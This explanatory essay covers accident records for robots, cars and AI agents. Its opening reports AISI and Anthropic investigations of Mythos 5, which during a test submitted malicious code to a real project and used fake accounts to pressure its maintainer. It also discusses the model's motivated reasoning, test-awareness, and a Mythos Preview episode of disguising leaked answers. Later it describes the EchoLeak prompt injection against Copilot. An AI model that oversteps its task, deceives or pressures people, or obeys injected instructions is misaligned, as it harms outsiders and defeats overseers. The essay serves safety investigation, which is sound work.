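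In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute found no real-world harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that the institute had already tightened the security of its tests and now wanted to know how far the model itself was at fault.

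During the run, the model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it targeted them only because it didn't know they were real, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's full technical report. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code. They replaced wording that misdescribed real people as simulated, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. Another AI system simulated the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

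Researchers ran Mythos 5 at nine levels, from no added statements to all 16, with 25 runs at each level. The attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 statements in place the model continued in every run. When the researchers instead stopped and asked the model about the situation, it needed only about four statements, on average, to answer more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Missing information therefore can't explain why the model continued at this point in the run, since it could answer the question correctly and still act against its answer.

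Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model continued in three runs out of 25. They find it worrying that the model ever continued, though they point out that such an instruction would normally come from the user or the system's standing instructions, not a summary. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. Still, the drop from 25 runs to three is the largest effect in these replays, and 16 relevant facts had not produced a comparable one.

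Anthropic edited the model's notes too, at different points in the run. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that explicitly warning the model, before the attack began, that its actions could harm real people cut the share of replays in which it went ahead from 83 to 13 percent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when the researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real. Telling 2 percent from 5 with any confidence would take roughly 300 replays of each kind. Anthropic calls this tendency to continue "momentum". After several steps, the model's own progress notes showed it treating the approach as already approved.

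The two sets of replays seem to give conflicting results on whether warnings work, but they differed in both timing and content, and either difference might explain the conflict. Anthropic's successful edit came early and warned of harm, whereas AISI's statements came when the model was about to submit the code and mostly described the situation. Researchers could find out which difference matters by giving the same warning at several points in the run.

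Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, gives the 83 percent as the rate of attack from a particular point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Mythos 5 was much more likely than those models to attack once it had reached that point, but the figure doesn't show how often it reaches it.

### What stayed unexplained

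AISI attributes this behaviour to "motivated reasoning", meaning that Mythos 5 favoured whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its responses, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world, although Anthropic had released the model that June. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all in favour of simulation.

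That suggests bias, but the maintainer was in fact real, so a bad argument was always more likely to support the wrong answer, that the maintainer was simulated. A better test would include a simulated maintainer, to see whether the model then argued equally badly that the person was real. AISI also found that Mythos 5 argued badly more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability can't be the reason. Both pieces of evidence depend on what the model wrote, in its answers or its chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem), and Järviniemi and colleagues admit that they can't easily verify either.

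To find out whether the July run was a one-off, they also built 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, though Astra usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 8 percent. Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. Even so, a regulator who had relied on the earlier rating would have had little warning of the July run.

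Newer Claude models did far better, with rates of 1 percent or less. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved, or the newer models may more often recognise that they are being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned in its chain of thought that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the later Claude models mentioned this much more often. AISI says it can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Replays can't easily settle the question, because a replay is also a test that the model may recognise.

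The largest gap is in the training history. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded finished tasks and so favoured models that reach convenient conclusions. They call their evidence indirect because they had no details of how Anthropic trained the model. They could show that the model behaved differently when questioned and when working, but only somebody with the training records could properly investigate why. Anthropic has those records, but its own conduct is in question. AISI is also in an awkward position because it investigated a run that its own test conditions had made possible. It is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation group, for a separate review. For some earlier incidents in its own tests, Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. Such an arrangement is closer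 to Bovens's idea of a forum than a published report is, provided METR can keep asking questions.

### What researchers can see inside

A language model converts each piece of text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms step by step to produce the next word. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers, often called features, that accompany a particular idea, such as deception. They can then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Finding an active pattern is like finding a suspicious entry in a log, while changing it is closer to a replay in which investigators alter the model's internals instead of its instructions.

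A designer's tools can reveal things that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts, Anthropic's tools found signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, though its written reasoning didn't mention this.

Internal evidence can also undermine an innocent explanation. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes behaviour that Anthropic found while working on Mythos Preview but did not see in the final version. The model had accidentally seen answers it wasn't supposed to have. It submitted one of them, but widened its stated margin of error so that the answer would look less suspicious. As it did so, features that researchers associate with avoiding suspicion and with strategic manipulation were active. This evidence would have made it difficult for the company to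 call the episode a statistical slip. It is weaker as proof of a motive, because a feature's name is the researchers' interpretation, and a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" might also be active when a model is reading a detective story.

This research might help resolve the dispute over the newer Claude models. Researchers could weaken the internal patterns that appear when a model suspects it is being tested, then run AISI's scenarios again and see whether the attacks return. Anthropic tried something similar with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported in its 2025 system card that misbehaviour rose in some cases. If the attacks returned, the company could hardly claim that better training had solved the problem. If they didn't, its claim would be stronger, though weakening a pattern may have other effects on the model. The experiment requires access to the model's internal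 numbers, so for most leading models a regulator depends on the developer to run it or give someone else access.

Researchers can't yet fully explain why a model took a particular action, but they could test some of the explanations that AISI left open. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. That would fit their replays, in which the model answered questions well but behaved badly in the middle of a task. When the model answers that an attack would harm a real person, certain internal patterns accompany that answer. Researchers with access to the model could check whether the same patterns are active while it attacks. If they are absent, the training probably did not carry over to this kind of work. If they are present but something else outweighs them, Anthropic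 would have a different fault to explain, which would probably need a different repair.

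## What an accident record must contain

Researchers could replay the Mythos 5 run only because AISI had kept a detailed transcript. Most investigators have only what the designer chose to store before knowing what would go wrong. An accident record should contain enough detail for an investigator to tell possible causes apart. If two causes would have left the same entries, nobody can tell from the record which one was responsible, however long it is.

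The delivery robot braked too late for the pedestrian. Its object detector scores how likely each shape is to be a person. At least five explanations fit the accident.

| Possible cause | What a good record would show |
|---|---|
| Dirty lens | Blurred images, probably for some time before the accident |
| Misclassified shape | A clear image of the woman, with a low score for "person" |
| Slow processor | A clear image and a high score, then a long wait before the command to brake |
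| Faulty brakes | A prompt command, after which the wheels keep turning |
| No time to stop | A prompt command and normal braking, but no view of the woman until she was too close |

If the robot stores only its speed and its brake commands, all of these causes except the faulty brakes look the same, because in each case the command comes just before the impact. Storing those two values a thousand times a second wouldn't help. Adding the detector's scores, with the time of each image, would identify the slow processor. The investigator would still need the images to tell whether the lens was dirty, the detector misread a clear view, or the woman was out of sight.

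Accident investigators usually ask what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) recommends using why-because analysis to answer the second question. Investigators draw a graph of the events that led to the accident and check each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one.

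An invented case tests the method. Rose, an elderly woman, falls while reaching for a high cupboard, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. Rose remembers nothing after the fall, and a paramedic says only that the robot was moving about aimlessly. The robot's log shows that its connection to the flat's network hub had been failing on and off, including when Rose fell, and that its sensors were producing bad data. The robot had been asking aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the requests. The log can't show what was wrong with the sensors, but the cleaner mentions wiping the whole robot with disinfectant every week.

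Even with healthy sensors, the robot could not have raised the alarm, because the connection was down. An investigator who applied the check strictly might therefore drop the disinfectant from the list of causes, and the damaged sensors might then cause the next failure. Winfield and colleagues keep the disinfectant in their graph and recommend that the cleaner stop using it. That seems right, since the purpose is to prevent future accidents, and it means a record should also cover faults that made no difference in this one.

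### Aircraft and cars

Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. Modern recorders log more than 1,000 parameters, including control positions, autopilot settings and the condition of components. According to Webb, Jirotka and colleagues in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, a typical recorder takes key readings several times a second, and a second recorder captures voices and other sounds in the cockpit. The sound matters because the data may show that a pilot cut the power to an engine, while the conversation shows which engine the pilot thought was on fire. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues put the data recorder's capacity at 17 to 25 hours, enough to cover most whole flights before new data overwrites the oldest.

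A car's event data recorder keeps far less. It continuously records to temporary memory and saves the last few seconds if a crash is severe enough or an airbag goes off. The US road safety regulator's rule *Event Data Recorders* (NHTSA, 2024) applies only to light vehicles whose makers choose to fit a recorder, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5 percent of light vehicles from the 2021 model year have one that complies.

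The 2024 rule raises the requirement from five seconds of data at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. This applies to seven measurements: speed, accelerator or throttle, brake, engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering. Makers must record the first three, and must meet the new standard for the other four if they record them. A car that records all seven would keep about 1,400 readings instead of 70. Makers were due to comply by September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed this. A quarter of each large maker's vehicles must now comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031, so a new car sold in the US today may still keep only five seconds of data.

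The longer period comes from a study by researchers at Virginia Tech. Five seconds of data missed when the driver began to steer in 80 percent of rear-end crashes, 64 percent of intersection crashes and 88 percent of crashes in which the car left the road. A recorder would need about 20 seconds to capture drivers' actions in 90 percent of cases, mostly because approaching and crossing an intersection takes a long time. If intersection crashes are excluded, 12.3 seconds would be enough. SAE International, an engineering body, objected that the study measured how long drivers' actions last but did not show that more data would help find the cause of a crash. General Motors said eight seconds was plenty.

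SAE has a point, since extra seconds are useful only if they help distinguish between causes. Sometimes they would, because the last three seconds before a crash might look much the same whether a driver ran a stop sign or stopped, looked and pulled out too soon. A road engineer would want to know which happened.

The faster sampling is easier to defend. At two readings a second, a driver can press and release the brake between readings and leave no trace. More frequent readings also help investigators spot drivers who hit the accelerator by mistake. Even at ten readings a second, the timing is imprecise, because NHTSA allows a reading labelled "one second before the crash" to come from any time between 1.1 seconds before impact and the impact.

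A crash can also cut off the car's battery, so the recorder needs enough backup power to move its data into permanent memory. Carmakers cited the larger power reserve and extra memory when they asked NHTSA for more time.

None of the seven measurements shows whether a person or the software was driving. IEEE standard 1616.1 covers a separate data store that records this. In 2026, IEEE's vehicular technology group urged NHTSA to adopt the standard, but NHTSA's new rule covered only the timetable and reports on how many vehicles comply. UN rules require more. Regulation No. 160, which has applied to all new cars and vans in Europe since July 2024, requires a recorder that captures 23 kinds of pre-crash data. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a separate store that logs when the system was switched on or off and when it prompted the driver to take over.

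Even together, the two kinds of store would fail the test for an accident like the robot's, because they record who was in control and what the vehicle did but not what the software detected. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, suggested recording object detection and how sensors gradually degrade. Other groups asked for a trigger that would cover crashes with pedestrians, which may slow a car too little to set off the recorder. NHTSA left new kinds of data to a possible future rule and did not change the trigger.

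### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. In 2022, Winfield and colleagues published a draft open standard that specifies what the recorder should store. One record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person, and another describes the contents of the recorder. The rest hold the robot's data, and when the memory is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. The standard sets no minimum retention period, so how long the data is kept depends on how much memory the maker provides.

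The robot's data can include the position the software demanded from each motor and the position the motor reached, which an investigator would compare to detect faulty brakes. The record also has a field for the time on the robot's own clock, in case it differs from the recorder's. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot.

One field holds a code for the robot's decision and, if the maker wishes, a reason. In the standard's example, a small wheeled robot turns left and gives the reason "obstacle detected". The same record contains the readings of its eight infrared sensors. Six read 0.05, but two neighbouring ones read 0.23 and 0.15, so an investigator can check that something was there. A logged reason is much more useful when the record also contains the data that should support it. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021),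 Winfield describes an early version that includes a number with the decision, such as a turn of 40 degrees. An investigator could then also check whether the wheels' movement matched the software's decision.

The draft is weaker on how much a maker must record. Nearly all the fields for the robot's data are optional, so a recorder could comply and still store little of use. The suggested rates are one reading every two seconds for motors and short-range sensors, and one camera image every ten seconds or less often. Those rates might suit a slow laboratory robot, but a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel three metres between readings and 15 metres between images. It might pass the whole shop without taking a picture.

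### How much the delivery robot should store

At two readings a second, the robot moves 0.75 metres between readings, and somebody could step out of a doorway in that time. At ten readings a second, it moves 0.15 metres. If each reading takes 200 bytes, enough for the robot's position, wheel speeds, brake commands and detector scores, ten readings a second come to 7.2 megabytes an hour. Compressed video at one megabit a second comes to 450 megabytes an hour, more than 60 times as much.

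The designer can therefore keep the readings much longer than the video. If the robot works 12 hours a day, 30 days of readings take about 2.6 gigabytes and two days of video take 10.8, so both fit on a 16-gigabyte memory card.

Twenty seconds of recording, as in a car, would be too short because the robot covers only 30 metres in that time. If its mistake was the route it chose at a corner 100 metres back, it made that mistake more than a minute before the collision. The collision may also be too gentle to trigger anything, and the pedestrian may not report it until she has had her wrist X-rayed the next morning. Two days of video would still include the collision then, but not if she complained the following week. The robot should therefore protect the recording from being overwritten whenever it brakes hard or touches something, and the company should do the same as soon as anyone complains.

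Regular readings can also hide the order and timing of events. If the detector recognises the woman and the software sends the brake command between the same two readings, both events appear in the same entry, and the investigator can't tell how long the software took. The investigator can identify a slow processor only if the robot stores the exact time at which it took each image, scored it and sent the command.

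### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, a British research project, built recorders for robots and staged accidents to test them. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) sets out the plan. An actor would play an 85-year-old woman with a care robot, and volunteers who didn't know the plot would find and treat her. Outside investigators would then get the robot's log and the witnesses' statements, and have a day to work out what had happened.

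In the April 2022 pilot, five colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the parts, and only the one playing Rose knew the full story. Winfield (2022) reports in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* that two investigators from Oxford correctly worked out the robot's role from the log and sometimes unreliable testimony. A new pair did the same that July. In June 2023, another team investigated a staged case in which a robot dog had distressed a girl after a virus changed its behaviour, and they found the cause. RoboTIPS staged only the investigation, partly because acting out psychological harm to a child raised ethical problems.

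*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the most informative trial, a staged accident involving a powered frame that helps a warehouse worker lift. The frame's recorder stored 12 values once a second. Six came from muscle sensors and the control decisions based on them, and the other six gave the position, torque and temperature of the elbows.

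In the story, Paul is wearing the exoskeleton when he argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the machine's strength to push him, and Paul denies it. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and goes back to lifting boxes alone. A box falls on his face and he is found unconscious. He later says the exoskeleton stopped responding, so he couldn't shield himself. His manager thinks he was upset and made a wrong movement.

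Two investigators inspected the scene, interviewed six people and then read the log. It showed no arm movement during the argument, which suggests that Paul didn't push Mike. But the muscle data was missing because of a real, unplanned fault that day, so the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion. The sampling rate is another reason for doubt, because a shove can begin and end within a second.

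They were much more confident about the box. Every value in the log had dropped to zero when Paul fell, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had disconnected it as part of the plot. The log was therefore evidence for Paul against a manager who blamed the nearest operator, as people did in the accidents Elish studied.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but they also report that zeros could mean the recorder had failed. They recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. Without one, the log alone did not distinguish between the two causes. The witnesses helped to distinguish them, because Paul described a robot that had stopped responding and the paramedic had found it too stiff to move.

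The investigators struggled to read the muscle-sensor and control data, and wanted a tool for plotting values and replaying events. They also thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions, but worried that a log can be persuasive even when it is incomplete. To reduce this risk, one investigator could read the log first while the other interviews the witnesses without having seen it.

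These trials are encouraging, but they can't show how much the recorders helped. No team investigated the same accident without a log, and the people who built the recorders also helped plan the accidents. A better trial would give half the teams witnesses but no log, and count how many teams in each half reached the right answer.

### What an agent's log must separate

A software agent's log needs an entry for each step rather than each tenth of a second. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a full log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent received before it started, including the task, its standing instructions and its list of tools. The execution is the cycle in which the model writes its reasoning, uses a tool and reads the result, which sometimes repeats thousands of times. The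 outputs are the final answer and, in a test, the grade.

A test that reports only whether an agent passed or failed has the same weakness as an accident record with too little detail. An agent that fails a programming task because of a typing error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project. Flaws in the test can also cause failures. When Kirgis and colleagues read the logs from a test in which agents serve airline customers, they found that mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered one measure of the agents' reliability by nearly 50 percent.

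The inputs can be hard to keep because several companies may supply them. In the invoice case, the model maker, the application builder and the bookkeeper's employer might each hold part of what the model received. If nobody stored the combined text, an investigator can't be sure that the model received the instruction to ask first.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a scheme for deciding what to keep, which sorts causes into three kinds and matches each to the information that would test it. System causes come from how people trained and built the agent. Contextual causes come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handled the task, and the paper stresses that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. The table applies this scheme to the invoices.

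| Kind of cause | Possible example | Information that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The builder's software dropped the instruction to ask first | Logs from each software component, records of changes, documents on training |
| Contextual | The request was vague, or the tool deleted files permanently without warning | The request, the files the agent read, the tool's version, permissions, errors and state |
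| Cognitive | The agent took originals for duplicates | The chain of thought, replies and actions |

They divide cognitive errors further into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. The agent may have overlooked a column marked "original", or seen it and misunderstood it. It may have understood that the files were originals and decided to delete them anyway. Or it may have chosen the right files and then typed the wrong folder name. Each error would probably look different in the log, if the log records both what the agent read and what it did.

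These causes can all occur together, since a cognitive error usually has system or contextual causes. If the agent misread a badly labelled column, the model maker could train it to check and the employer could fix the label. An investigator still needs to tell the causes apart to know which of these repairs would have prevented the deletion.

### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. Security researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential information, without the user doing anything. This attack is a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads. Aim Labs reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it.

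The public knows how the attack worked, but not why it succeeded. The software around the model failed to filter out the email or stop confidential information from going to an outsider. Because the software's design is secret, the public can't tell whether the filters were weak, badly placed or missing. The public also knows little about which other emails would have worked. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden text from a user's request, or it may have distinguished them and followed the hidden text anyway.

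Those explanations call for different repairs. A better filter would help against recognisable attacks, while a model that obeys instructions it has recognised as suspicious needs different training. Limiting what Copilot can send to outsiders might help in either case. Without knowing which explanation is right, people outside Microsoft can't judge whether its fix dealt with the cause or only blocked emails like the one it was shown. Ezell and colleagues say that to find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the model's chain of thought, and the records of Copilot's defences before and after the fix. The chain of thought would be the best evidence of whether the model recognised the attack, if it gives the model's real reasons, which it doesn't always do.

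Such records may be deleted or never stored. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored. If the bookkeeper's firm had such an arrangement and kept no log of its own, investigators might be unable to go further.

### What a replay needs

A replay can sometimes distinguish between two possible causes of an accident when the log cannot, but it requires information that an ordinary log omits. The most important is the exact version of the model. A company may withdraw a model or update it without changing its name, and testing the successor does not establish how the original behaved. The investigator also needs the version of the surrounding software and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice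 of words.

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices. With the same seed, inputs and settings, a model should produce nearly the same text again, though small differences in hardware arithmetic can still change a word. Investigators can manage without the seed when they compare rates over a hundred runs, as in the invoice example in the last section. The seed is still worth keeping, because if a replay that uses it differs a lot from the original, something is probably missing from the reconstruction.

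The state of the tools is the easiest thing to lose, because the agent changes it as it works. To replay the deletion, investigators need a working copy of the archive as it was before the agent deleted anything, or a simulation like the one AISI used for Mythos 5. Recorded replies from the tools aren't enough, because a replayed agent may open a folder that the original agent never opened, for which there is no recorded reply.

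The delivery robot's video has a similar problem, because compression discards detail and the detector may score the stored image differently from the original. For a fair replay, the robot should keep the exact images its detector received around the collision. An uncompressed colour image of 1,280 by 720 pixels takes about 2.8 megabytes, so 20 seconds at ten images a second takes about 550 megabytes. Storing images at that rate all day would take far too much space, but the robot can hold the latest 20 seconds in temporary memory and save them when it brakes hard.

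### Showing that nobody changed the log

After an accident, the company that holds the log may have a reason to alter it. The draft standard for robots ends each record with a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents. If a faulty memory card garbles the record, the code no longer matches, but someone who edits the record on purpose can calculate a new code.

A chain of cryptographic hashes makes this harder. A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. The recorder calculates each fingerprint from the new record together with the previous fingerprint:

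fingerprint 1 = H(record 1)
fingerprint 2 = H(record 2, fingerprint 1)
fingerprint 3 = H(record 3, fingerprint 2)

Here H is the hash function. Suppose record 500 contains the time of the brake command, and somebody changes it to half a second earlier. Fingerprint 500 then no longer matches the record. If they replace that fingerprint, fingerprint 501 no longer matches either, and so on to the end of the log.

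A company that controls the whole log could still recalculate every fingerprint from record 500 onwards. The robot should therefore send its latest fingerprint to somebody outside the company, perhaps once a minute. The company can then rewrite at most the last minute of records without being caught. A typical fingerprint takes 32 bytes, so this needs less than two kilobytes an hour, and the recipient learns practically nothing about what the robot saw. When the recorder overwrites old records, it has to keep the fingerprint of the last one it erased, because an investigator needs it to start checking the remaining records.

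The chain can't show that a record was true when the recorder wrote it, or that the recorder wrote down everything that mattered. For example, a robot that never stores its detector's scores can still have a perfect chain. The chain also can't restore deleted records. In its comments to NHTSA, IEEE's vehicular technology group warned that outsiders could erase crash data through a car's diagnostic port, and recommended locking the data with encrypted digital keys. It would also be wise for the delivery robot to send a copy of its records elsewhere straight after a collision, before anyone can tamper with it.

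## Which systems should keep records, and who may read them

A recorder costs money, and its contents may help somebody sue the company that paid for it. Winfield would still make it illegal to operate an autonomous system without one. The argument for compulsory recording has four premises:

1. However carefully people design automated systems, some will cause serious harm.
2. Investigators often can't find the cause without a record made at the time.
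3. Finding the cause of one accident helps to prevent others.
4. Companies left to themselves record too little, or don't hand over what they record.

If all four premises are true, the law should require records, at least where accidents are bad enough to justify the cost. Hardly anyone disputes the first, but there are objections to the others.

The second looks weaker for learned systems, because a log may not reveal why a model did something. If the delivery robot's detector misclassified the pedestrian, the log shows the mistake but not what in the training led to it. The company still knows to work on the detector rather than the brakes. A good record also makes a replay possible, as it did after the Mythos 5 incident.

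The third premise holds only if the people who could fix a fault hear about it. A driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving, while a company can install a better detector in every robot in its fleet. But other companies whose robots have the same fault learn nothing if the record stays private. Existing databases of AI incidents don't help much. Ezell and colleagues point out that reporting to them is voluntary, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought.

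The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. Carmakers voluntarily fit crash recorders to nearly all new American cars. Companies want data to improve their products and to defend themselves in court, but they also decide what to store and who sees it. Electrek describes a wrongful-death suit over a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. The court found that Tesla held thousands of pages of records it had not produced, and a Tesla witness said that staff could find them by clicking on links. Tesla then delivered about 123,000 pages four days before a hearing on sanctions, and the judge called them "virtually useless".

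Fear of liability could also lead a company to record less. A company that voluntarily records its failures gives claimants evidence that a less careful rival never creates. This is an argument for requiring both companies to keep records, so that neither gains by staying ignorant of its failures.

### Cost, privacy and zero retention

Storage cost is a weak objection to keeping records for most systems. A million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) take up roughly four megabytes. An agent that handles five million tokens a day would produce 3.6 gigabytes of text in six months, which costs pennies a month to store. Video and copies of whole archives cost much more, so how long they are kept matters.

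Privacy is a better objection to keeping records. The delivery robot films everybody on the pavement, and a bookkeeping agent's log may contain clients' bank details. Some business customers therefore ask for zero retention, under which the model maker stores none of their inputs or outputs. A law firm might reasonably not want its clients' secrets on another company's servers, where a hacker could steal them or a court could order their disclosure.

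The record doesn't have to be deleted, though, as long as the law firm is the one holding it. A better contract would require the customer to keep the full log, while the model maker keeps only the model version, the settings and a cryptographic fingerprint of each exchange. After an accident, investigators could check the customer's copy against the fingerprints, even though the model maker never stored the text. Somebody could work out a very short text from its fingerprint by trying likely ones, so the software should mix a random number into each fingerprint and leave that number with the customer.

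A duty to keep records also doesn't have to let anyone browse them. The robot can overwrite nearly all its video without anyone watching it, and the company can open the rest only after a collision or complaint.

### Which systems need a record

Suppose a company's 1,000 delivery robots have 40 collisions a year, each doing £5,000 of harm. Recorders let the company find and fix a fault that causes a quarter of the collisions and that nobody would otherwise have found. If the recorders cost £20 per robot per year, the company spends £20,000 a year to prevent £50,000 of harm, so they are worth having. If each collision did only £500 of harm, the recorders would prevent £5,000 of harm a year and wouldn't be worth the cost. If witnesses would have revealed the fault anyway, the recorders would have saved nothing.

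The case for recording depends on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether other evidence of the cause would survive. These factors leave out privacy, which is a reason not to record, and the victim's interest in learning who should pay compensation, which is a reason to record even if the accident could never happen again.

| System | Likely harm | Evidence without a log | Sensible record |
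|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Usually a long wait, but death or injury if the doors or brakes fail | The machinery, which a mechanic can inspect | Door, brake and position readings, and faults |
| Chatbot | Usually a wrong answer that the user can check, occasionally dangerous advice | Often the user's own copy of the conversation | Model version and settings, with conversations kept briefly unless somebody complains |
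| Care robot | Lasting injury or death | Perhaps none, if the person lives alone and can't remember | Sensor readings, decisions and the state of the connection, with images only from around a fall or an alarm |
| Agent that can spend money | Loss of savings, through payments that a bank can't always reverse | A bank statement, which shows the payment but not the reason | Every step that led to a payment above a small limit |

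A lift that keeps learning, like the one in Matthias's example, should also save a copy of its settings whenever they change, because by the time the mechanic arrives, it may have changed the settings that caused the failure. A lift with fixed rules doesn't need these copies.

The spending agent may lose evidence just as quickly. If instructions hidden in a web page led it to pay a fraudster, the fraudster can delete the page that evening, so the agent should store what it read as well as the address. The spending limit that triggers a proper record should also apply to the day's total, or an agent could make 500 payments of £9 without leaving one.

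The chatbot is the hardest of the four. Its conversations are often the most private, and most do no harm, which is a reason to delete them soon. But in the rare serious cases, the user may be dead or too ill to complain within a few weeks. It would help if a relative or doctor could ask the company to preserve a conversation without being allowed to read it, though this would still miss cases where nobody suspects the chatbot.

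### Investigating without assigning blame

Aviation deals with the fear of liability by separating the safety investigation from the question of who is liable. Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, while a different agency regulates airlines. People injured in a crash can't use the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, although the court can still hear the underlying facts.

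The separation makes it easier for a pilot or engineer to admit a mistake. It also lets investigators recommend a repair for a likely cause even when they couldn't prove that anyone was at fault. They can also look beyond the pilot. Ezell and colleagues describe an aviation scheme that classifies causes at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision, and the organisation itself. An investigation that uses such a scheme is less likely to stop at the nearest operator.

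The flight recorder model is hard to apply to privately held logs. After a plane crash, a public body takes possession of the recorder. The log of a scoring model or software agent is usually on a company's servers, so an investigator has to ask the company for it and trust the answer. Air accidents are also rare enough for a public body to study the serious ones closely, whereas a lender might refuse thousands of people in a week.

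A promise not to use the log in court would also badly weaken some victims' cases. After a plane crash, passengers' families can often rely on wreckage, radar and air traffic recordings, but the pedestrian with the broken wrist may have only the robot's log. The law could instead protect what people tell safety investigators, and the investigators' own conclusions, while leaving the raw log available to the court. Engineers could then speak freely, and the company couldn't keep the log out of court by handing it to an investigator.

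In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a 2025 US trial over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, the judge excluded the National Transportation Safety Board's opinions and findings of probable cause from an earlier report, according to Tesla's (2025) motion for a new trial. The jury still saw the car's own data, after a long dispute over whether the data existed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A system's log must cover events relevant to spotting situations in which it may become dangerous or may have changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

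The article lists required log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. These must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. Because there is no such list for scoring models, a lender could plausibly argue that a log of scores and error messages is enough, even though an auditor couldn't tell from it whether the model had received the right person's credit file.

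The AI Act requires providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) to keep logs for at least six months, unless EU or national law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. These rules appear in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

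Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control. Suppose a hiring platform runs on another company's language model under a zero-retention contract. The model maker has no log to keep, so the platform and the employers that use it have to hold everything an investigator might need. Article 25 requires the platform and the model maker to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the platform needs to comply. They would be wise to specify in that contract who stores the text the model received, since the Act doesn't cover this.

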